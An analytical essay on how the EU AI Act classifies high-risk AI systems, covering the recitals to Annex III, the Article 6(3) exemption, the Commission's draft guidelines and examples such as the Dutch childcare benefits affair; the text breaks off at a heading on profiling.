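# Why the EU AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk: the recitals behind Annex III and the Article 6(3) exemption

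## How the recitals define and justify the high-risk category

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, adopted it on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and imposes light duties or none on most ordinary software. The high-risk category falls between these two groups. A high-risk system may be sold or put into use in the EU only if it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these requirements apply to the provider, the company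 or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Others apply to the deployer, which uses the system under its authority.

Article 6 sets out the rules for which AI systems are high-risk. Annex III lists specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The Act opens with 180 recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers give their reasons. Their reasons for the high-risk category are in recitals 46 to 63.

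### What a recital can and cannot do

The leading case on the legal force of recitals is *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), case C-162/97, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Communities. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed that the authorities associated with difficult calvings. An EU directive barred member states from obstructing the use of such semen once another member state had tested and accepted the bulls. One of the directive's recitals warned against "any impairment of the pedigree", and the Swedish court asked whether this entitled Sweden to make an exception. The Court of Justice held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to justify an exception to the provisions of the act. It still used the recital to explain the rule, reading the acceptance tests as the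 directive's way of protecting the pedigree.

The Court of Justice of the European Communities gave a fuller statement in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), a dispute over export subsidies for cheese. A German court had asked whether cheese meant for processing fell outside the subsidy, because a recital described the rates as calculated for cheese that people eat directly. The Court replied that a recital also cannot support a reading "clearly contrary" to the wording of the provisions. Recitals are therefore mainly useful where the wording is unclear. The British government's notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe the usual method, which is to start from the words of the legislation and, if they are ambiguous, look to the recitals, among other things, for its purpose.

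Under Recital 46, the high-risk category should cover only systems with "a significant harmful impact". A company that sells software for filtering job applications, for example, cannot use that sentence to take its product off the Annex III list, because the Court refused that kind of derogation in the cattle case. It can use the recitals to argue about the meaning of an unclear word in an article, such as "significant", which the Act does not define.

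### The product route

Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk category. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is a safety component of a product under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or that is itself such a product. The product must also be one that requires a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. Recital 47 justifies this route on grounds of physical safety and gives autonomous robots and medical diagnostic systems as examples. Recital 50 lists the main product groups, including toys, lifts and medical devices. Recital 49 describes an indirect arrangement for vehicles, aircraft, ships and trains, in which the Commission takes the high-risk requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

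Under this route, an AI system can be high-risk even if the medical device containing it is medium-risk. EU medical device law requires outside assessment for medium-risk devices as well as high-risk ones, and the AI Act bases its classification on that requirement rather than on the device's risk grade. Under Recital 51, the device stays medium-risk under medical device law even when the AI system is high-risk under the AI Act.

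The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amending law (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs outside assessment only because of a problem that doesn't affect health, such as some radio interference. The amendment also moved machinery into the indirect group, so the factory robots in Recital 47 will get their AI requirements mainly from machinery law, which the Commission must adapt by 2 August 2028.

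### The stand-alone route

The other route is for what Recital 52 calls stand-alone systems, which are neither products of this kind nor safety components of them. The operative rule, Article 6(2), classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk without setting out a test of risk. Under the test in Recital 52, a stand-alone system belongs in the category if its intended purpose brings with it "a high risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and if it is used in one of the pre-defined areas. The assessment takes into account both the severity of the possible harm and its probability.

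Recital 52 explains how the lawmakers chose which uses to list in Annex III. Providers and courts do not apply it to individual products. Showing that harm is improbable in its own case does not take a provider's listed system out of the high-risk category, unless the system meets the conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption. An unlisted use is not high-risk under Annex III, however dangerous it is.

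Article 3(12) defines a system's **intended purpose** as the use the provider intends for it, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Classification therefore depends more on what the provider has written and advertised than on what the software could do. The same language model might be a drafting aid in one product and a tool for ranking job applicants in another, and only the ranking tool would fall under Annex III.

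A provider could therefore try to avoid the high-risk category by marketing a system for general use without naming specific purposes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to prevent this. They interpret a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. The draft also notes that, under Article 25, a deployer that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

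The Commission's reading is sensible as policy but fits the Act's text somewhat poorly. The Act deals with foreseeability under a separate concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the draft itself says is by definition outside the intended purpose. A provider whose brochure promises a tool for any task has arguably specified every task, but that is harder to say of a provider whose documents merely don't mention hiring or credit. The question may well reach the Court.

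Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Act has no formula for combining the two, no scale and no cut-off, so it does not settle how a rare catastrophe compares with a frequent small injustice. Article 7(2) adds more detail, setting out eleven criteria for future changes to Annex III. According to Recital 52, the lawmakers used the same methodology and criteria to draw up the original list.

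Several of the criteria mainly concern the severity of harm. The Commission must consider how intense the harm could be and whether it could reach many people or fall disproportionately on one group. It must also consider whether those affected depend on the outcome and cannot reasonably opt out, whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer, and whether anyone can easily reverse the result. Other criteria relate more to the probability of harm. They cover how widely people use the system or are likely to use it, how autonomously it acts and whether a human can override it, and whether reports or documented allegations of harm already exist. The rest concern the system's purpose, the data it processes, its benefits, and the protection existing EU law offers.

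The Commission has to weigh benefits when it changes the Annex III list, although the test in Recital 52 covers only harm. The criterion on reversibility almost always has the same answer, because under Article 7(2)(i) outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, and those are the only outcomes at issue.

A system that meets the other conditions still falls outside Annex III unless it is used in one of eight pre-defined areas. Software that advises farmers on pesticide doses, for example, could seriously harm people and rivers if it went wrong, but it fits none of these areas. The Commission cannot add it alone, because Article 7(1) only lets it add or modify uses within the existing areas. Adding a ninth area would require Parliament and Council to pass an ordinary amendment of the Act.

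### How much risk is enough

The lawmakers did not keep to one expression for the level of risk that matters.

| Provision | Wording | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 46 | "significant harmful impact" | Reason for keeping the category limited |
| Recital 52 | "high risk of harm" | Basis for choosing the stand-alone systems |
| Article 6(3) | "significant risk of harm" | A listed system that does not pose this is exempt |
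| Article 7(1) | risk "equivalent to, or greater than" that of listed systems | The Commission may add a use |
| Article 7(3) | no longer "any significant risks" | The Commission may remove a use |

Taken literally, Recitals 46 and 52 set different standards. An impact is something that happens, so the phrase in Recital 46 leaves out probability, while the phrase in Recital 52 includes it. "Significant" also sounds like a lower bar than "high". If it is, a listed system can pose a risk that is significant but not high. Such a system should not be on the list under the reasoning of Recital 52, but it stays there under Article 6, because the exemption covers only systems that pose no significant risk and the article prevails over the recital.

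The drafters may have used these words loosely. The European Commission uses yet another wording in its draft guidelines, which describe the category as systems posing a significant risk to health and safety "or an adverse impact on fundamental rights", without "significant" before "adverse impact". But a provider near the borderline has to apply the wording of Article 6(3) without guidance in the recitals on how much risk is significant.

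### Which interests count, and why the category is limited

Harm here means harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Recital 48 lists about fifteen rights, or groups of rights, from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They include obvious candidates such as privacy, non-discrimination and the right to a fair trial, as well as less expected ones such as consumer protection, intellectual property and the right to good administration. The recital describes the extent of the damage to these rights as "of particular relevance" to classification, which puts the emphasis on severity.

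The recital separately mentions children's specific rights under the Charter and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and the need to consider their vulnerability. Annex III has no area for children, so this concern applies through other areas, especially education, and through the Article 7 criterion on people in a vulnerable position, which includes age as a factor.

Environmental harm is a weaker basis for classifying a system as high-risk. Recital 48 treats a high level of environmental protection as a fundamental right to consider when assessing how severe a harm is. However, no entry in Annex III is about environmental damage, and Articles 6(3) and 7 refer only to health, safety and fundamental rights. An argument based on environmental harm therefore has to show a risk to one of these. More generally, the list of rights in Recital 48 is much broader than the list of uses in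 Annex III, and a threat to a listed right does not by itself make a system high-risk.

Recital 46, by contrast, calls for a limited high-risk category. Foreign and European suppliers alike must meet the high-risk requirements to access the EU market, and the lawmakers wanted to "minimise any potential restriction to international trade". Recital 66 adds that no less trade-restrictive measures were reasonably available. The lawmakers plainly had trade law in mind when they wrote these passages, but the passages also give a provider some support for reading an Annex III entry narrowly, only if the entry is ambiguous.

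### The objection that the lawmakers judged risk in the abstract

The stand-alone route is therefore open to criticism. The lawmakers classified types of use rather than individual systems, so a carefully tested program for screening job applicants starts in the same category as a shoddy one, and its low error rate makes no difference at this stage. The lawmakers also showed no evidence for the types they chose. Recitals 46 to 63 contain no error rates, counts of people harmed or studies, and their reasons describe what systems "may" or "could" do. The footnotes refer to legislation and to one Commission guide on product rules. The Commission had published an impact assessment with its 2021 proposal, but the lawmakers did not cite it in these recitals.

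The best defence of classifying by type is legal certainty, one of the aims the European Union gives for the Act in Recital 3. A provider needs to know whether the requirements apply before it sells a system, when nobody yet has data on the harm the system does. If authorities had to estimate the risk of each system separately, those in different member states would reach different answers about the same software. Requiring statistics first would also delay regulation until people had lost jobs or benefits. Some harms, such as an accused person's inability to challenge a score in court, are also difficult to count.

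The Commission can also change the list. It may add uses whose risk matches that of the listed ones, and may remove a use if it no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council can block either change. Under Article 112, the Commission must assess once a year whether Annex III needs changes and report its findings to Parliament and the Council. Every four years it must also evaluate whether the annex needs new areas.

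These provisions only partly answer the criticism. To add a use, the Commission compares its risk with the risk of the uses already listed, but the Act contains no measurement of those risks, so the comparison rests on an unquantified judgment. Article 112(11) also directs the AI Office, the Commission's own AI department, to develop "an objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels. That instruction is useful, but awkward given Recital 52's statement that the original list already followed a methodology. Legal certainty is a good reason to classify by type of use, but it does not explain why these uses are on the list and others are not. The recitals offer arguments for that selection, some of them strong, but no measurements.

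### High-risk does not mean lawful

Under Recital 63, classifying an AI system as high-risk does not indicate that its use is lawful under other EU law or under national law. The recital's examples are laws on data protection and on the use of polygraphs and emotion detectors. Annex III lists polygraphs for the police, but a member state that forbids its police to use them can keep that ban. The area headings for biometrics, law enforcement and migration all include the words "in so far as their use is permitted".

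Under the same recital, the Act is not a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one. A binding provision, Article 2(7), supports this by keeping EU data protection law in force alongside the Act. The European Union widened the main exception in 2026 with a new Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias.

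### Dates and the draft guidelines

The European Union has postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for the product route from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, technical standards and guidance were late, member states were slow to set up their authorities, and keeping the original schedule risked a sharp rise in costs. These reasons do not concern how dangerous the listed uses are, and the amendment did not change Annex III or Article 7. Systems on the market before the new dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

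The Commission's guidelines were also late. Article 6(5) set a deadline of early February 2026, 18 months after the Act entered into force, but the Commission did not publish its draft until 19 May 2026. That draft was for consultation, and the board of member state representatives was to discuss it further before a final text was adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and the draft acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the amending regulation by seven weeks. It correctly anticipates the new application dates, but still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 for systems already on the market.

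## Why infrastructure, education, work and essential services are on the list

Recitals 55 to 58 give the lawmakers' reasons for points 2 to 5 of Annex III. For infrastructure and emergency calls, the main worry is that a faulty system will cause deaths. For schools, jobs, benefits, credit and insurance, the main worry is that a system will wrongly deny people something they cannot easily do without.

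### Critical infrastructure

Point 2 lists AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, their failure may endanger life and health "at large scale" and noticeably disrupt ordinary social and economic activities. One water network serves a whole city, so a single fault can affect many people, and the failure of a safety component leaves them unprotected against the accidents it was meant to prevent.

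The recital defines safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its two examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A water company can pump water and a cloud computing centre can process data without these systems, but nobody would get a warning before a pipe burst or a fire spread.

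On this wording, AI that runs the infrastructure may fall outside point 2, because the service needs it. The Act's general definition of a safety component is wider. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure could endanger people or property. For infrastructure, the European Commission looks mainly at the protective function. Its draft guidelines exclude a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, for instance at 15-minute intervals. The Commission concedes that errors in those forecasts could destabilise the grid and interrupt supply, but it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the recital's concern about large-scale disruption.

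Software that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, but software that analyses live traffic data to improve the flow, without triggering any change itself, is not.

The European Commission is less convincing when it explains the second result partly by saying that traffic systems "can function without it". Under Recital 55, a safety component is by definition something the infrastructure can function without. The Commission reaches the opposite conclusion about a system that detects overweight loads on weak bridges, which it compares to an emergency button because the bridge can be managed without it. The Commission may mean that a network can function *safely* without the analytics, which would be a better test. Two of its electricity examples are also nearly identical. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support operators' decisions counts as a safety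 component, but one that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check does not.

The Commission also narrows point 2 to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical under the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. Two identical pressure monitors can therefore be classified differently depending on which water company buys them. The provider may not know which classification applies, because an operator need not disclose its status. The Commission replies that providers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that operators can demand compliance in the contract without saying why. This would work in practice, but it fits poorly with a classification that is supposed to depend on the purpose the provider declares before sale.

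### Education

Point 3 covers four uses: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what people have learned, assessing the level of education they should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. Recital 56 welcomes AI in education but says these systems "may determine the educational and professional course of a person's life" and so affect their ability to earn a living. Badly designed systems may also be intrusive, violate the right to education, and repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, people with disabilities or people of certain ethnic origins.

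The livelihood argument applies much more strongly to university admissions than to a weekly spelling exercise. The European Commission accordingly treats an evaluation as covered if it feeds into a grade or qualification, but not if it only helps the student improve. A learning assistant that reports on each unit is covered when the teacher uses its reports to set end-of-term grades, while a pronunciation trainer is not covered when only the student uses its corrections.

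Point 3(b) of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A tutoring program that measures what a pupil has learned and then sets harder or easier material seems to do this, yet the Commission puts adaptive learning systems outside the category. The recital gives the Commission's view some support, since the choice of a pupil's next exercises rarely determines their career. But a recital cannot override the annex's wording, so a provider of adaptive software would be unwise to treat the question as settled.

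The recital's reason for listing exam monitoring also applies to plagiarism checkers, but the annex does not list them. Point 3(d) covers only behaviour "during tests", so software that watches students through a webcam for signs of cheating is high-risk, while a program that checks submitted homework or essays for plagiarism is not. A false finding of plagiarism can end a degree, just as a false alarm in an exam can.

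### Employment and platform work

Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. Point 4(b) covers decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, the allocation of tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance. Recital 57 justifies both by their "appreciable impact" on career prospects, livelihoods and workers' rights. It repeats the warning about historical discrimination, which is especially relevant to hiring because software that learns from a firm's past choices will also learn the prejudices behind them. It adds that systems for monitoring workers may undermine privacy and data protection.

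The European Commission gives a further reason, the imbalance of power and information between recruiters and candidates. This helps to explain why the Act treats two tools differently even though they could use the same ranking method. A tool that an employment agency uses to rank candidates and suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, but an app that a jobseeker runs privately to rank vacancies is not, because the employer neither controls it nor sees the results.

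The largest addition in Recital 57 concerns platform workers. Point 4(b) refers only to "work-related relationships". On that wording alone, a ride-hailing company could argue that its drivers are independent businesses and have no such relationship with it. Under the recital, these relationships should "in a meaningful manner" include people who provide services through platforms. This leaves little room for that argument, though it doesn't settle whether a driver is legally an employee.

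One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is an online platform that scores self-employed tutors on student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If a tutor's score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, the system suspends the account for a month, and if low ratings persist, it closes the account permanently. The Commission treats this as termination, although the tutors have no employment contract. A delivery app that tells couriers where it expects high demand is not high-risk, provided that couriers can ignore the tip without penalty and the platform does not record who followed it.

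The Commission also goes beyond what Recital 57 mentions. It would classify a consumer website that ranks self-employed people for odd jobs as a recruitment system under point 4(a), because the ranking affects who gets work. This reading is possible because the area's title includes "access to self-employment", but it would cover many online marketplaces whose operators do not consider themselves recruiters.

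The European Commission reads the word "and" differently in two points of Annex III. It takes point 4(b), on systems that "monitor and evaluate" workers, to cover systems that do either, but takes point 3(d), on systems that "monitor and detect" in exams, to cover only those that do both. The recitals could explain the difference, since Recital 57 has "monitoring or evaluation" and Recital 56 has "monitoring and detecting". A company selling software that only monitors workers could still argue that the annex, which uses "and", is the binding text.

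### Public benefits and the Dutch childcare affair

Point 5 lists four uses in essential services, which are services people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. Recital 58 gives a separate argument for each use.

The lawmakers included public benefits because people who apply for healthcare, social security or housing support typically depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authority that decides. An AI system that helps to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such support may therefore damage their livelihood and infringe their rights to social protection, non-discrimination, dignity or an effective remedy. The lawmakers add that the Act should not hamper innovation in public administration where systems pose no high risk.

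A small difference in function or use can determine whether a system is high-risk. According to the European Commission, a public authority's system that suggests personal invitations to mammograms is high-risk if it also evaluates whether each woman is eligible. But a system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside this high-risk category, provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

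The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a good test of the dependence argument. The Dutch tax administration paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to score applications for the likelihood of errors. Officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand, without knowing why the model had flagged them. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

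Early estimates put the number of wronged families at about 26,000, and the Dutch compensation scheme later recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The model caused part of this. It exposed people without Dutch nationality to more scrutiny, and it flagged parents as suspicious for reasons that neither they nor the officials could examine. Much of the financial ruin had other causes. The administration read the law strictly, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. A parent who could not prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs could therefore lose the whole year's allowance and owe many thousands of euros. Officials also labelled parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. In some cases they stopped the payments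 of everyone who used a childminding agency under suspicion, and those investigations started from the agency rather than the model's scores.

The affair supports the lawmakers' claim about dependence, because parents had already spent the allowance on childcare and a demand for repayment could push them into debt for years. It also supports the European Commission's decision to treat flagging as high-risk even when a human then takes over. The Commission's closest example to the Dutch case is a system that flags applications for sickness benefits that show signs of irregularity or fraud, which a case handler then investigates. The Commission includes this system in point 5(a) because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A model like the Dutch one would very probably be on the list today.

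But a perfectly fair and accurate model would still have flagged parents with small errors in their paperwork, and they would have faced the same all-or-nothing rule. The high-risk category addresses how a system selects people and does not soften the legal consequences that follow.

### Credit, insurance and company size

The lawmakers treat credit scoring as high-risk because a score determines whether people can get money, housing, electricity or a telephone contract, and because it may repeat existing discrimination or create new forms of it. A credit agency's scoring system is therefore high-risk even if a landlord or phone company, rather than the agency, uses the score to turn somebody away.

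The European Commission does not count systems as high-risk if they assess people only for services it considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards, holiday loans and borrowing to trade securities. A system used for both essential and non-essential lending is high-risk, and the provider has to show that a system is only for non-essential lending. The Commission also excludes systems that only set the price of credit, even when they rely on a credit score. This follows the wording of point 5(b), which does not mention pricing, but an unaffordable interest rate excludes a borrower about as effectively as a refusal.

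Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Lawmakers were concerned that badly designed systems for these tasks may lead to financial exclusion, discrimination and serious consequences for people's life and health. The point covers a system that reviews life insurance applications using age, health and family history. It does not cover car and home insurance, which is consistent with that concern.

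The European Commission also treats the handling of health insurance claims as outside the high-risk list, reasoning that checking a claim is different from assessing a risk or setting a price. It acknowledges that the result may affect people's enjoyment of their insurance. For a patient waiting for treatment, a wrongly refused claim may well be worse than a high premium, so here too the reason for the listing applies to systems the list leaves out.

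The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 exempted systems from the credit and insurance entries if micro or small enterprises provided them and put them into service for their own use. The Presidency suggested dropping these exemptions before the next trilogue, the three-way negotiation with Parliament and the Commission. It made the suggestion in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 25 September to the member states' ambassadors. It wanted a compromise, and it also argued that the effect of harmful systems on fundamental rights "would not depend on the size of the company". The final Act does not include the exemptions.

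The Presidency's reason is right about the individual, since losing a mortgage harms a family just as much when the lender is small. It is weaker on the number of people affected, because a small lender's system will usually affect fewer people, and the Act also treats that number as relevant to risk.

### Emergency calls and triage

The fourth argument in Recital 58 is closer to the one about infrastructure and does not mention discrimination. Systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or prioritise emergency patients "make decisions in very critical situations" for people's lives, health and property. If a system wrongly gives a caller low priority, the caller may die before anyone can correct the mistake.

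The European Commission's high-risk category includes some systems that only assist the person answering an emergency call. An assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps to classify its severity is high-risk. A system that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out relevant keywords is not, because it leaves the classification to the human. The distinction is logical, but a transcript that drops the words "not breathing" could do as much damage as a wrong classification. The distinction is clearer for wildfires, where software that models how a fire may spread is not high-risk unless it also gives clear recommendations on where to send crews.

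### Exceptions that stand in the recitals but not in the annex

Under Recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. Point 2 of Annex III does not contain this exception, but it uses the term "safety component", which the recital can help to interpret. The European Commission therefore excludes a system that monitors an electricity company's network for intruders. The exception is debatable in terms of risk, because an attack on a water plant could harm as many people as a burst main.

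The exception for capital requirements is harder to reconcile with Annex III. Under Recital 58, systems provided for by EU law to calculate how much capital banks and insurers must hold should not be high-risk. But point 5(b) excepts only systems used to detect financial fraud, and point 5(c) has no exception at all. A bank that calculates its capital for a portfolio of household loans has to estimate how likely the borrowers are to default, which looks very much like evaluating their creditworthiness. Under EU banking law, the bank is also expected to use those estimates in its lending, so calculating capital and evaluating creditworthiness are difficult to separate.

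The European Commission distinguishes banks' AI systems by their purpose. A system that only calculates capital requirements is outside point 5(b), but it falls inside if it also scores loan applicants. If a bank uses two systems and one feeds the other, only the scoring system is high-risk. The recital therefore interprets "creditworthiness" as a question about access to credit and is not a separate exemption. A non-binding text probably can't do more than that, so a bank that uses a single model for both purposes doesn't benefit from the recital.

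On fraud detection, Recital 58 is narrower than the annex. It covers only systems "provided for by Union law" to detect fraud in financial services, whereas the exception in point 5(b) has no such condition, and the annex prevails. The European Commission overstates the recital in its chapter on insurance, where it says that under Recital 58 fraud detection should not be high-risk "in general". A benefits office would be wrong to rely on that comment to keep a fraud model out of the high-risk category, because the Commission's own example of flagged sickness benefits contradicts it.

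## When a listed system is not high-risk: the Article 6(3) exemption

Software that sorts the post in a university admissions office can fall under the same Annex III entry as software that decides who gets in. Article 6(3) therefore takes some listed systems out of the high-risk category. A provider can use this exemption, which negotiators and the Commission also call the filter, if its system meets at least one of four conditions and does not profile people. The exemption does not apply to AI that is high-risk under the product route.

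### How the exemption arose

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no exemption, so every system in Annex III would have been high-risk. The Council's position of December 2022 exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to an action or decision, such as systems for translating text for information or managing documents. Under Parliament's position of June 2023, a listed system would have been high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that saw no such risk would have had to notify the national authority, which would have had three months to object.

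The Presidency of the Council of the European Union tried to combine the two in a note of 25 September 2023. Under its "rule-exception approach", listed systems would be high-risk by default, and providers would decide whether an exception applied. The draft had three criteria for an exception: a narrow procedural task "of low complexity", a task that confirmed or improved an "accessory factor" of a human assessment, and a preparatory task. It replaced Parliament's notification procedure with documentation, registration and later checks. Parliament still wanted looser criteria that would leave providers more freedom.

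The negotiators met on 2 and 3 October, but the talks on classification were "inconclusive", the Council of the European Union recorded two weeks later. On 13 October Parliament's Legal Service wrote a non-paper (an informal document) on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. According to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*, the Legal Service criticised the exemptions, but the leading members of Parliament kept them. Digital Watch calls the document a legal opinion, but Parliament replied to a request for it under the EU's access rules, in Schmalenberger (2023), *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, that its Legal Service had not produced a formal opinion on the matter.

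The negotiators agreed on the mechanism on 24 October. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported two days later that they had settled the wording of Article 6. The text in the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November has all four of today's conditions. The one on detecting decision patterns was not in the September draft. It probably entered the text before the 24 October deal, since Digital Watch already lists it in the revised text that members of Parliament proposed after the legal criticism.

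An earlier version of the profiling rule appeared in a recital in the Council's 2022 position, which stated that profiling "should not typically be considered of accessory nature". This wording allowed for exceptions, but the September 2023 draft removed them by making any listed system that profiles people high-risk.

### Material influence and the human reviewer

Under Article 6(3), one way for a system to pose no significant risk is by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53 explains that such a system has no impact on the "substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. A program that makes a scanned letter searchable normally meets this condition, but one that suggests refusing an application does not, even if the official is free to disagree.

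A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a human to approve each result. The European Commission argues in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not change what a system is for. It adds that high-risk systems are themselves required to have human oversight, so it would be odd if oversight also exempted a system from the requirements. Many of the uses in Annex III involve software that assists an official, teacher or recruiter, so exempting every system whose results a human approves would exempt much of the list.

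The human's role can still help show that the software's task is only procedural or preparatory, for example when a caseworker reads the whole file and decides without any suggestion from the software.

### The four conditions

Recital 53 gives a reason and examples for each condition.

| Condition | Reason for the lower risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | The task is so limited that using it in a listed area does not increase the risk | Structuring data, sorting documents into categories, finding duplicate applications |
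| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | The system only adds a layer to a person's work | Improving the tone or style of a drafted document |
| (c) Detecting decision-making patterns or deviations from them | The system follows a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review | Checking afterwards whether a teacher departed from a grading pattern |
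| (d) Preparatory task | The output has very little effect on the assessment that follows | Indexing, searching, linking data, translating initial documents |

The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For condition (b), it stresses that the lawmakers wrote "improve", not "review". The system may refine a finished result but may not produce a materially different one, or change anybody's rights or legal or economic position. Yet one of its examples of a permitted system is software that flags errors and contradictions in finished work. If that software finds a mistake in a decision to refuse a benefit, the flag is useful only if somebody may then change the decision. The Commission presumably means that the official, not the software, must make the change, but it doesn't quite say so.

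Condition (c) allows software a more substantial role. It may compare a finished assessment with earlier ones, and a person may then revise the assessment in light of the comparison. The Commission sets three limits. The human assessment must be complete, the software must not work out criteria from old decisions and propose a new result, and the review must be "meaningful and comprehensive". An official who clicks through a list of flagged cases without reopening the files would not meet the review requirement.

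Under condition (d), the task has to come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. The Commission's example is a tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and internal guidelines. The tool provides general information and does not analyse the claimant's case. A tool that recommends a result for the case would not qualify. A tool that reads the claimant's file to choose which provisions to display is harder to classify, because it has already started to analyse the case.

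### An admissions tool and a visa tool

University admissions are on the Annex III list because they can shape a person's career. But suppose a university buys a tool that only sorts applications by level of study, which the applicants have stated themselves. The European Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task, so the exemption is available.

The provider then adds a feature that labels documents in each file as "useful" or "less useful". The Commission excludes this from condition (a) because the label is a value judgement about material relevant to the decision. Condition (d) is unlikely to exempt the feature either, because the label evaluates material in a particular case. An admissions officer with 400 files to read will probably spend less time on a reference marked "less useful", and that can change who gets an offer.

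In the next version, the tool ranks the applicants. Ranking is not a narrow procedural task, and it is profiling because it evaluates people's abilities from their personal data. Profiling rules out the exemption, even if the ranking met one of the four conditions, and even if a committee reads every file and often departs from the ranking.

The Commission makes a similar distinction for visa applications. An exempt tool may scan the files, convert them to text, put them into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. Exactness matters because a tool that treated near-duplicates as duplicates could hide the corrected version of a document. An exempt tool may not rank documents in a way that evaluates them, hide any of them, suggest next steps or assess credibility.

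In another of the Commission's examples, software that flags incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant could also count as procedural. This is harder to accept because, if the software wrongly flags a complete form the day before a deadline, the applicant may lose the place or the visa without anyone having assessed the application.

### Split systems and agents

Under the European Commission's approach, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that would each be exempt. For example, one module might extract marks from school certificates, another might check for missing documents, and a third might find similar files from earlier years. If the provider has set them up to produce a list of suggested offers together, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several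 steps, when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise says that an agent's classification depends on where it is used, not on its architecture.

A component can remain exempt if it is separable and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence an individual case. This condition is strict, because a text-extraction module feeds almost everything that comes after it. The visa scanner could lose its exemption if the same provider connected it to a program that scored applicants' credibility. The outcome is less clear when a different company makes that connection, since the scanner's maker may know nothing about it.

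The Commission is also inconsistent about agents. In one paragraph, it applies the rule only where the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. In another, it denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Under the second wording, an agent that only filed visa documents would be high-risk if it exchanged data with other agents that did equally harmless work. The first wording is better because, like the Act, it makes classification depend on purpose.

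### Why profiling always closes the exemption

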